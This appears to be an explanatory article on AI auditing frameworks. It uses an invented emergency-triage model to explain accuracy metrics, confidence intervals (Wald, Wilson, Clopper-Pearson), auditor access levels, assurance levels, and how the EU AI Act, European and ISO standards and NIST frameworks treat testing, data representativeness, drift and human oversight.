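# Algorithmic auditing frameworks: testing protocols, statistical validation of performance claims and drift monitoring

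## What an AI audit is and the terms it uses

An AI audit is a systematic check, against stated criteria, of an AI system, the organisation that builds or uses it, or a claim about it. It ends in a reported finding. The word "audit" and much of the other vocabulary of AI auditing come from accounting, where an outside examiner checks a company's books on behalf of investors who cannot do so themselves.

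People use the word "audit" loosely. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, used it in *Auditing algorithms* (2022) for anything from reading governance documents to testing a system's outputs to inspecting its inner workings. The regulators warned that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide advice but not assurance. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) treats an audit as a source of information that regulators, courts or buyers still have to understand and act on.

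### The four parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a general guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. An audit therefore has four parts: a subject, a criterion, evidence and a finding.

In an invented example, a company sells hospitals a triage model, a program that reads the vital signs and intake notes of patients arriving at an emergency department and flags those who need a doctor immediately. The company describes the model as "95% accurate" in its brochure, and a hospital wants to know whether it can rely on that figure.

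The subject is whatever the auditor examines. Here it could be the model alone, the model together with the screen where nurses see its flags, or the company's procedures for building and updating the model. The auditor has to choose one and record the version number.

The criterion is the requirement or claim with which the auditor compares the evidence. "95% accurate" is a performance claim, a statement of how well a system does a task, but it is too vague to audit because it leaves out which patients it covers and who decides the right answer. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires that an auditor be able to form an unambiguous opinion on each criterion from evidence the auditor can obtain. A claim that meets this requirement might read, "On adults arriving at this hospital, version 3.2 agrees with a panel of senior doctors about urgency in at least 95%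 of cases."

ISO defines evidence as records, statements of fact and other verifiable information relevant to the criterion. For the triage model, the main evidence is a test set, a collection of cases that the auditor uses to measure the system and that the developer did not use to train it. Suppose it holds 1,000 past patients, each with the panel's verdict. System logs and the company's own test reports are also evidence.

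The finding is the result of comparing the two, which is that the model either meets the criterion or does not. An audit with several criteria produces several findings, from which the auditor draws an overall conclusion. This last step separates an audit from a test, which yields observations about behaviour under particular conditions. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), an auditor must also judge whether the evidence is adequate for the claim and state the limits of that judgement.

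### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Suppose the test on 1,000 patients gives these counts.

| | Urgent, according to the panel | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised a flag | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Model raised no flag | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. The model correctly flagged 30 urgent patients and correctly left 920 others unflagged, so its accuracy on this sample is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, which is consistent with the brochure's claim.

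Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom the model flags, here 30 out of 60, or 50%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it leaves unflagged, here 920 out of 940, or about 98%. The model misses half of the urgent patients, but its overall accuracy doesn't show this. A program that never flagged anyone would still be 94% accurate, because 940 of the 1,000 patients were not urgent.

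Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. If the same model were used at a trauma centre where 300 in 1,000 arrivals are urgent, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its accuracy would drop to about 83.5%. An accuracy figure is close to meaningless without a description of the patients it was measured on. An auditor who accepts "95% accurate" as the criterion without asking for sensitivity and specificity may well issue a finding that is true but of no use to the hospital.

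### Samples, populations and confidence intervals

In statistical terms, the hospital's future patients are the population, the whole group it wants to know about. The 1,000 test patients are a sample, the part of that group the auditor measures. A different 1,000 would have produced slightly different counts, so 95% is an estimate.

A confidence interval expresses how far such an estimate might be off. It is a range that the auditor computes from the sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If many auditors each drew their own 1,000 patients and each computed a range this way, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the model's true accuracy. Nobody can tell from a single range whether it is one of the lucky ones. (That 95% has nothing to do with the 95% in the brochure.)

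A standard method puts the triage model's accuracy between roughly 93.5% and 96.2%. The accuracy measured on the sample meets the claim of "at least 95%", but the true figure could easily be lower, and the auditor has to decide in advance whether that counts as a pass. The sensitivity estimate is much less precise, with an interval from about 38% to 62%, because it is based only on the 60 urgent patients. Even a large test set can include too few urgent patients to measure sensitivity precisely.

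A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients are sampled. If the 1,000 patients had come from a different hospital with younger patients, the interval would be just as narrow, but the estimate might be wrong for this hospital.

### Who performs the audit

ISO sorts audits into three types by the auditor's relation to the organisation it audits. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation checks itself or hires someone to act on its behalf. In a second-party, or customer, audit, a buyer or another interested party checks a supplier. Third-party auditors, such as certification companies and regulators, are independent of both the developer and the user. The triage company's quality team, the hospital's procurement office and an accredited laboratory could each audit the same model.

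The main reason to prefer the laboratory is its independence, since the company's staff have an interest in a good result. Diakopoulos would not call a check by the team that built the product an "audit", and suggests "evaluation" instead. The audited company often pays the outside auditor, which complicates the auditor's independence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* accepts this arrangement, which is the norm in financial auditing, if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

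The same work distinguishes direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the company runs them and the auditor examines its procedures and results. Direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping, but indirect verification is cheaper at scale. Readers of a third-party report should find out which method was used, because "independently audited" can mean that no outsider ran the model.

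### Auditing an organisation and testing a system

A management-system audit examines an organisation's processes: its policies, division of responsibilities and records. ISO's guide covers audits of this type, and can be used for other purposes only if special thought is given to the competence they need. Testing a system measures what the system does, so passing a management-system audit does not imply passing a test, or the reverse.

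Suppose the triage company has a written policy against releasing any version with an accuracy below 95%. An auditor samples its release records, sees that staff followed the policy every time, and correctly reports conformity. The model still misses half of the urgent patients, because the policy doesn't cover sensitivity. In the reverse case, a laboratory tests version 3.2 and finds it excellent, but a month later the company ships version 3.3 untested because no procedure requires a test. The laboratory's finding was also correct, but it covers only version 3.2, which the hospital no longer runs.

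In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part and treats the result as if it applied to the whole. At companies that build the most capable AI systems, this can happen when an auditor looks only at the best-behaved of many models, when the company changes a filter or setting after the audit, or when components that are safe individually may be unsafe in combination. They propose making the whole company the main level of analysis, which suits their question of whether a developer is managing its risks. A hospital buying one model has more use for a good test of that model and some evidence that the vendor will repeat the test.

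*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how aerospace auditors match evidence to the question by testing at the level where a fault would occur. A fault of the whole system therefore calls for a test of the whole system. The paper points to the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Integration failures in the control software and in pilot training were primary contributors. AI evaluation mostly tests at a lower level. In a 2025 count cited in the paper, more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. In the hospital example, the full system includes the nurse, who may or may not look at the flag.

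### Levels of access

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on what they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the system and see its outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard this as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. The auditor can use this access to fill in the table of counts above, but only if the right answers are also available. Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, observed that an auditor who has real inputs but no record of the true outcomes can hardly judge performance. For checking a claim like "95% accurate", the panel's 1,000 verdicts are more useful than access to the code.

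Black-box evidence covers only the inputs that the auditor tried. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so rare failures can go undetected. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur are more confident, holding that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only for the version and settings that the auditor queried.

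Grey-box access adds some internal information. For the triage model, this might be the risk score behind each flag, which the auditor could use to work out how many more urgent patients a lower threshold would catch. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The auditor can then search for failures far more efficiently, study which internal mechanisms produce them, and retrain the model slightly to check for hidden harmful abilities.

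The fourth kind, outside-the-box access, covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor with this access can check whether any of the 1,000 test patients were also in the training data, which would inflate the score, and whether the company ran other tests and left them out of the brochure. An auditor with only white-box access can't check either.

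Auditors who are more independent of a model's owner tend to have less access to the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical white-box investigator as the model's owner, the typical grey-box investigator as a business that deploys someone else's model, and the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator. Because the regulator has the least access, its evidence supports less confident conclusions. However, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), users and external researchers often see behaviour in real use that never appears in controlled tests.

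### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to the people who rely on it. Accountants offer two levels of assurance, and AI auditors have adopted the terms for both. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) defines these terms in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013).

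For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the company's accuracy statement is, in all material respects, fairly stated." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The auditor may examine fewer items, or rely more on questions to staff and less on tests of the company's controls. The auditor then states the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statement is wrong. An auditor can reach this conclusion after relatively little work, which a hurried reader may miss, so the IAASB expects a limited-assurance report to describe in more detail what the auditor did.

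Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, since auditors test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB holds that the level of assurance is a matter of professional judgement and does not ordinarily lend itself to quantification. A 95% confidence interval measures sampling uncertainty, so "95% confidence" does not mean the same as "reasonable assurance", though the interval can be part of the evidence behind an auditor's opinion.

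Brundage and colleagues extend the two strengths into four AI Assurance Levels for the developers of the most capable systems. At the lowest level, limited assurance, auditors typically work for a few weeks with black-box access to one system, and they take the company's statements largely at face value. The second level takes months and adds grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. The third requires white-box access over several years. The fourth aims to detect deliberate deception by the company. In January 2026 they described the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. They loosely estimated that an audit at the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000.

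### Five components and their evidence

Standards bodies and industry most often propose five components for an AI audit, and each relies on a different kind of evidence.

Edge-case testing uses controlled tests to try the system on inputs at or beyond the limits of normal use, or on rare combinations of ordinary conditions, such as a patient with a dangerously low temperature and a half-blank intake form. Confidence intervals for performance claims are based on statistical theory, which links the number of test cases to the strength of the claim they can support.

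Representativeness is how closely a dataset matches, in the respects that matter, the population on which the hospital will use the system. Researchers study it by examining the datasets and by reporting performance separately for subgroups, which are parts of the population that share a trait such as age or skin tone. Drift is a change after release in the patients who arrive, in the relation between their symptoms and the right answer, or in the model itself. Detecting it requires observing the system in use.

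The fifth component is documentation of human oversight, the arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop the system. The documents can show that a nurse had the authority to overrule the triage model, but experiments with people are needed to find out whether nurses notice when the model is wrong.

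## What written standards and frameworks ask auditors to check

An auditor needs criteria before testing the triage model, and most auditors take them from a law, a technical standard or a voluntary framework. A company must obey a law, but it can ignore a standard unless a law, regulator or customer requires it. It can use as much or as little of a framework as it likes.

ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the European standards bodies use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. An auditor can fail a company for breaking a "shall" but can only remark on a neglected "should". A text that appears to cover all five components may therefore contain very few requirements that an auditor can enforce.

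### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "providers", the companies that develop "high-risk" systems and put them on the market. Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use. One entry is emergency patient triage, so the model in the hospital example would fall under the Act if the company sold it in the EU. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 72 covers the period after release.

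Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must look for foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses these, but they must suit the system's intended purpose.

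Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place where the system will be used and the people it will be used on. Data from a children's hospital would clearly be unsuitable for a system used in a general emergency department. The article provides no measure for deciding whether data from a general hospital in another city would be suitable.

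Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to keep technical documentation, including signed and dated test reports and the expected accuracy both overall and for particular groups of people. Under Article 12, the system must record events automatically in logs, which Article 19 requires the provider to keep for at least six months. Article 13 requires the provider to give the hospital instructions for use that state the expected accuracy and the circumstances that could lower it.

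Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For systems that use faces or other bodily traits to identify people at a distance, the article generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

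Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with consistent performance throughout the system's life and resilience to errors and faults. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metric. The article sets no minimum and does not mention confidence intervals, so a provider could declare "95% accuracy" with no margin of error.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and analysing performance data after release, to check that the system still complies. It does not specify how far performance must fall before the provider has to act.

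The EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reported that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed them by 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, but left the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the requirements apply from August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

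### The European standards behind the Act

The Act describes results and leaves most of the methods to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Providers may comply in other ways. However, the Commission explains that once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that meets it has a "presumption of conformity", and a public authority that disagrees has to disprove compliance. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

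EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the standards written for the Act to reach this point. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that a standard covers, so a triage company that follows EN 18286 gains it for its quality management system but not for the accuracy of its model.

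A separate series of draft European standards, prEN 18229, covers accuracy, and its drafters reorganised it in 2026. The catalogue entries *prSRPS EN 18229*, from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), and *prEN 18229-2*, from Germany's (DIN), still show the earlier division into two parts. *AI Act and Standardization*, a status list that Portail Qualité published in Luxembourg in July 2026, shows three narrower parts, and DIN's project pages for accuracy and robustness add two more.

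| Subject | Old part | New part | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 1 | 1 | Draft for comment, May 2026 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | 1 | 3 | German consultation closed 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 4 | New project opened 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | 2 | 5 | New project opened 4 August 2026 |

The change can mislead anyone following cross-references. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for advice on testing accuracy, but Part 2 now covers transparency. The May 2026 draft on risk management still cites Part 1 under its old title.

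Standards work on accuracy and robustness, the subjects closest to performance claims and edge cases, is at the earliest stage in the series. Some drafting predates August, since DIN's entry for the old Part 2 dates from May 2025, but providers have only about a year until the Annex III duties apply. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is further along, and DIN (2026) held its German consultation from 11 September to 11 November. In July, Portail Qualité listed the standards on bias (prEN 18283) and datasets (prEN 18284) as still in development.

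CEN and CENELEC have shortened their standards process to catch up. Under an exceptional rule set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in public consultation can skip the formal vote. The committee then takes up the comments in the next version, so a first edition may reach auditors with known objections unresolved. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked for greater transparency in how these standards are developed.

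### Inside the European drafts

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the consultation draft of the quality management standard, defines quality as meeting the EU AI Act's requirements and, unlike the general quality standard ISO 9001, does not include customer satisfaction. The provider must turn the law into complete, unambiguous and verifiable system requirements that cover accuracy, robustness, data and human oversight.

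The testing clause is more specific than anything in the Act. The provider must write test plans that cover the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, record the test conditions so that others could reproduce them, and include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The clause contains no figures and does not mention confidence intervals.

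Other clauses require each version of a system to be identifiable and linked to its evidence. The provider must also finish validating a modified system before putting it into service, even if the change is minor, so the invented triage company that shipped version 3.3 untested would fail. The provider decides how often to repeat validation.

The draft's data clause calls for procedures covering everything from acquisition to retention, but it includes no test of representativeness. The dataset standard defines metrics and a method for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *prEN 18284*, a summary by the EU-funded standards project StandICT.eu. If the final standard keeps them, auditors will find it much easier to check whether data is "sufficiently representative".

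Judging by the contents list that DIN (2026) published, the human oversight draft covers much more than record-keeping. It distinguishes review after the event, intervention in response to an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover how quickly a person must react, overload, and what to do when nobody could intervene in time. One clause covers testing for automation bias, which would need evidence about the people overseeing the software, such as nurses, as well as the software itself.

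Much of this checking uses logged data. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) groups the events to record by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations, spotting substantial modifications and monitoring after release. It relies on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

### International standards for management and testing

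Companies outside the EU, and many inside it, are more likely to encounter ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for organisations' AI management systems. Its Annex A lists 38 controls, including some on testing, monitoring in operation, event logs and data quality. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission, and it largely defines its own criteria for the controls it keeps. A certificate therefore shows that the company has a process for deciding how good its triage model should be.

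A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, so that these bodies are competent to assess AI companies. This should make certificates more consistent.

Neither standard gives a company an easy way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission requested EN 18286 because it considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires.

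For measurement, auditors can use the technical specification TS 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022), which covers classifiers, models that sort cases into categories such as "urgent" and "not urgent". It requires that the test set contain no samples that overlap with the training data ("shall"), but only recommends that test data be representative of the intended use ("should"). An auditor could therefore fail the triage company for testing on its training patients, but not for testing on patients who don't represent the intended use.

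The specification deals well with subtler causes of inflated scores. A model meant to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers may instead learn to recognise individual voices, and will score too well if recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data. Patients who visited twice could inflate the triage model's score in the same way. The way data is collected can also give away the answer. If every cat photograph is sharp and every dog photograph is blurred, a model can sort them by resolution alone.

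TS 4213 also warns about cross-validation, in which a developer splits one dataset into segments, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each segment has been used for testing. The developer then usually trains a final model on all the data. Nobody has tested that model, so the average score from the earlier rounds is only a rough guide to its performance. An auditor who finds a cross-validated figure in a brochure should ask for a separate test of the final model.

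A whole clause of the specification covers tests of statistical significance, which check whether chance could easily explain a difference, such as that between a model with 97.8% accuracy and one with 96.2%. No heading in the specification mentions confidence intervals. Significance tests suit a developer choosing between two models, but a hospital buying one model has more use for a confidence interval.

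A full international standard will replace the specification. According to ISO/IEC, the draft is open for comment by its members and extends the methods to regression (predicting a quantity), clustering and recommendation. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists 29 May 2026 as the draft's registration date in its entry *ISO/IEC DIS 4213*.

TS 42119-2 addresses test design by explaining how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. ISO/IEC (2025) put the final draft to a vote between June and August 2025. The draft includes risk-based testing, tests of data quality, tests of models and measures of coverage, meaning the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests exercise. It comes closer to edge-case testing than the other international texts, but it has no heading for pass marks.

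### Frameworks from regulators and industry

The main general text in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023. It calls for tests under conditions similar to real use, performance assessment "with associated measures of uncertainty", monitoring in production, and documented processes for human oversight. It explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

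In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for carrying out such tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation states its objectives, then constructs an assessment, runs it and interprets the results. Because the draft is a method for designing an assessment, the triage company's objectives determine whether it looks at edge cases or reports an interval. The comment period closed on 6 October. A separate NIST report, AI 800-4, covers monitoring after release.

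Another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), said in its AI Accountability Policy Report of March 2024 that an audit should at least be able to check claims about a system's fitness for purpose, performance, processes and controls. The agency listed risk mitigation, data quality, communication and governance as areas for audit criteria, but left the criteria themselves for others to write.

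In SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator told banks to test their models under conditions outside the range they ordinarily expected and to review them at least once a year. Banks were to compare forecasts with actual outcomes, generally using expected ranges or statistical confidence intervals. They were also to analyse overrides, cases where staff ignored or reversed a model's output, because frequent overrides suggest that a model isn't working as intended. Few later AI texts are as concrete about uncertainty or how to use oversight records.

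The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a checklist for AI auditing in 2024. It covers a description of the model, a map of the system around it, and tests for bias at each stage from data collection to use, with an optional adversarial audit. Its strength is that it has the auditor compare results between groups of people.

A voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025, covers providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Its appendix on evaluations calls for evaluations of the most capable models to have internal validity (the result is true of the test setting), external validity (it also holds outside that setting) and reproducibility. Evaluators must also try to draw out abilities that a model does not readily display.

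AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The company that developed it also works on insurance for these systems. The standard calls for outside parties to test them for harmful outputs and invented answers at least every three months.

### The texts compared

In the table, "heading" means the subject appears in a contents list or list of topics, and "none" means the text has no specific provision for it.

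| Text | Edge-case tests | Stated uncertainty | Representative data | Drift monitoring | Oversight records | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Resilience to errors and faults | Probabilistic thresholds, no intervals | "Sufficiently representative" | Monitoring plan, no trigger | Logs, description of oversight measures | Two reviewers for biometric matches; six months of logs |
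| EN 18286 (2025 draft) | Tests for foreseeable misuse | None in testing clause | Data procedures | Review of unintended changes | Oversight among system requirements | Provider's own limits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | General control on testing | None | Organisation's own data-quality criteria | Monitoring in operation | Event logs | No pass mark |
| TS 4213 | No heading | Significance tests | Recommendation only | Comparison with newer data | No heading | No pass mark |
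| TS 42119-2 (final draft) | Heading (coverage) | No heading | Heading (data quality) | No heading | No heading | No heading |
| NIST risk framework | Safe failure beyond the system's limits | Measures of uncertainty | Conditions similar to real use | Monitoring in production | Documented oversight processes | No pass mark |
| TEVV-Athlon draft | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice | No set list of tests |
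| NTIA list | Heading (risk mitigation) | No heading | Heading (data quality) | No heading | Heading (governance) | No pass mark |
| SR 11-7 | Conditions outside ordinary expectations | Confidence intervals or expected ranges | Data quality and relevance | Ongoing monitoring | Analysis of overrides | Yearly review |
| EU code, evaluation appendix | Drawing out hidden abilities | Validity and reproducibility | External validity | Elsewhere in the code | None | No pass mark |

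Data quality has the widest support in these texts, though they seldom specify how to measure representativeness. Uncertainty has the weakest support, and an auditor could apply most of the texts in full and still accept a claim of "95% accurate" with no estimate of its uncertainty. Monitoring is also common, but none of the texts specifies how far performance must fall before the company must withdraw or retrain a system.

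### The dispute over numerical thresholds

None of the texts specifies how accurate an AI system has to be. The numbers in them concern procedure, such as how many people must confirm a match or how often to repeat a test.

Defenders of this approach argue that any single figure would be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others. A sensitivity of 90% might be excellent for a tool that suggests which emails to answer first but unacceptable for one that screens blood donations. In a 2025 outline for a standard on AI testing, NIST let organisations choose the most appropriate approach for their own case, partly because AI systems have many levels of complexity.

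A fixed number also changes how organisations behave. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, draws on his career in technology risk to argue that organisations become good at showing that they completed an assessment, whether or not they assessed the right risk. He cites NIST's draft, which discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Marks would ask what the evaluation proved and what it left untested, rather than whether the system passed.

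The opposing complaint is that criteria without numbers are too vague for a model to fail them. Suppose the triage company sets its minimum sensitivity at 45%. Its model finds 30 of the 60 urgent patients, or 50%, and passes. A more careful competitor sets its minimum at 80%, and its model fails because it finds only 47 of the 60, or about 78%. Both audits are correct, but a hospital that compared only the pass or fail results would buy the less sensitive model.

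CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", and the European draft on quality management requires them to document limits for their tests. An auditor can then check whether a company meets its own limits and fail it if it doesn't. But neither provision stops the company from choosing limits that are easy to meet, and the phrase "or other suitable and verifiable measures" lets it avoid numbers altogether.

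A regulator can set a numerical threshold when the task is narrow enough, as in banking. Since 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international rules for banks, has had a test for models that forecast a bank's largest likely trading loss on 99 days out of 100. Losses should exceed a sound model's forecasts two or three times in 250 trading days. Up to four exceedances put the model in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone, where the bank must hold more capital. The test works because all the banks forecast the same kind of quantity and can check each forecast against the actual result the next day.

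The need for flexibility is therefore a strong argument against one threshold for all AI, but a much weaker one against a threshold for a single use. In emergency triage, for example, doctors could agree on how many urgent patients a model may miss. That figure doesn't belong in a general standard such as EN 18286, but a standard or purchasing rule for emergency departments could include it. Either would also have to state whether the measured value or the lower end of its confidence interval must meet the threshold.

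### What a document can prove

A standard shows what its drafters agreed to require, but not that systems built to it work better. Showing that would require comparing systems built with and without it. The presumption of conformity is not evidence of better performance either, because it is a rule about who carries the burden of proof in a dispute.

A company's signed test report, linked to a version number and a description of the test conditions, can show that someone ran a particular test on, say, version 3.2 and obtained a particular result. To find out whether the result was right, the auditor has to repeat the test or examine the data. The reproducibility requirement in the EN 18286 draft is valuable because it lets auditors repeat tests.

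A missing record can be more informative than a complete file. If the triage company has no record of testing the model on patients with dangerously low temperatures, an auditor can conclude that the company has no support for any claim about how the model handles them, even though it may handle them well.

Oversight records are the hardest to interpret. Suppose a hospital's log shows that nurses accepted a model's advice 400 times in a row. The log would be the same whether they had checked every patient and agreed each time or had stopped checking.

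## Statistical theory: how much testing a performance claim needs

Most standards let a company set its own accuracy threshold, and few address how many test cases its reported accuracy should be based on. An auditor can use statistical theory to work out which true accuracies are plausible, given the number of cases and errors. Before the test, the auditor can use the same formulas to calculate how many cases it needs.

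Suppose a laboratory tests the invented triage model on 500 new patients, and its results match those of the panel of doctors for 475 of them, or 95%. The company claims "at least 95%" agreement.

### Three intervals for the same result

Most introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval, where p is the measured accuracy and n the number of cases:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between measured and true accuracy in repeated samples. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. About 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. For 475 correct out of 500, the standard error is just under one percentage point, so the interval runs from 93.1% to 96.9%.

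The Wald formula is flawed because it estimates the uncertainty from the measured accuracy itself. If the model gets every case right, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, however few cases the laboratory tested. If the measured accuracy is just below 100%, the interval can extend above 100%.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. The auditor considers every possible true accuracy and keeps those for which the observed result is within 1.96 standard errors, working out the standard error from the accuracy under consideration instead of the measured one. With z = 1.96, this gives:

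[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities, which also describe repeated coin tosses, instead of the bell curve. Its lower end is the true accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting 475 or more right, and its upper end is the true accuracy at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of getting 475 or fewer right.

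| Method | 475 of 500 correct | 19 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 93.1% to 96.9% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 92.7% to 96.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 92.7% to 96.7% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |

With 500 cases, all three intervals include accuracies well below 95%, so the test has not established the company's claim. The choice of method hardly matters at that sample size, but it matters a great deal with 20 cases.

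### When each interval fails

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the different intervals contain a model's true accuracy. The title refers to the central limit theorem (CLT) and tests of large language models (LLMs). They simulated 80,000 test results, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, from models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing cases from the test set, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval did well at all four sizes.

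Those figures average over models with true accuracies from 0% to 100%, and the Wald interval does worse for very good models. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all of 100 test cases right about 13% of the time. The Wald interval is then "100% to 100%", which excludes the true accuracy, so the interval's coverage for this model is only about 87%.

Wilson intervals can also be unreliable when failure rates are very low. If a model fails on 0.17% of cases and is tested on 100, it has about a 16% chance of failing at least once. When it does, the 95% Wilson interval lies entirely above the true rate, so the interval contains that rate in only about 84% of tests. Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson for ordinary use, but an auditor has good reason to accept the extra width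 when testing a claim that a dangerous failure almost never happens.

They also recommend a Bayesian credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. If the auditor starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, the interval for 475 out of 500 is almost identical to Wilson's. The Bayesian method is more useful for measures that are not simple averages, such as the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged patients who really are urgent). No simple formula gives an exact interval for the F1 score, but the auditor can generate thousands of plausible versions of the table of counts, compute the score for each, and report the middle 95%.

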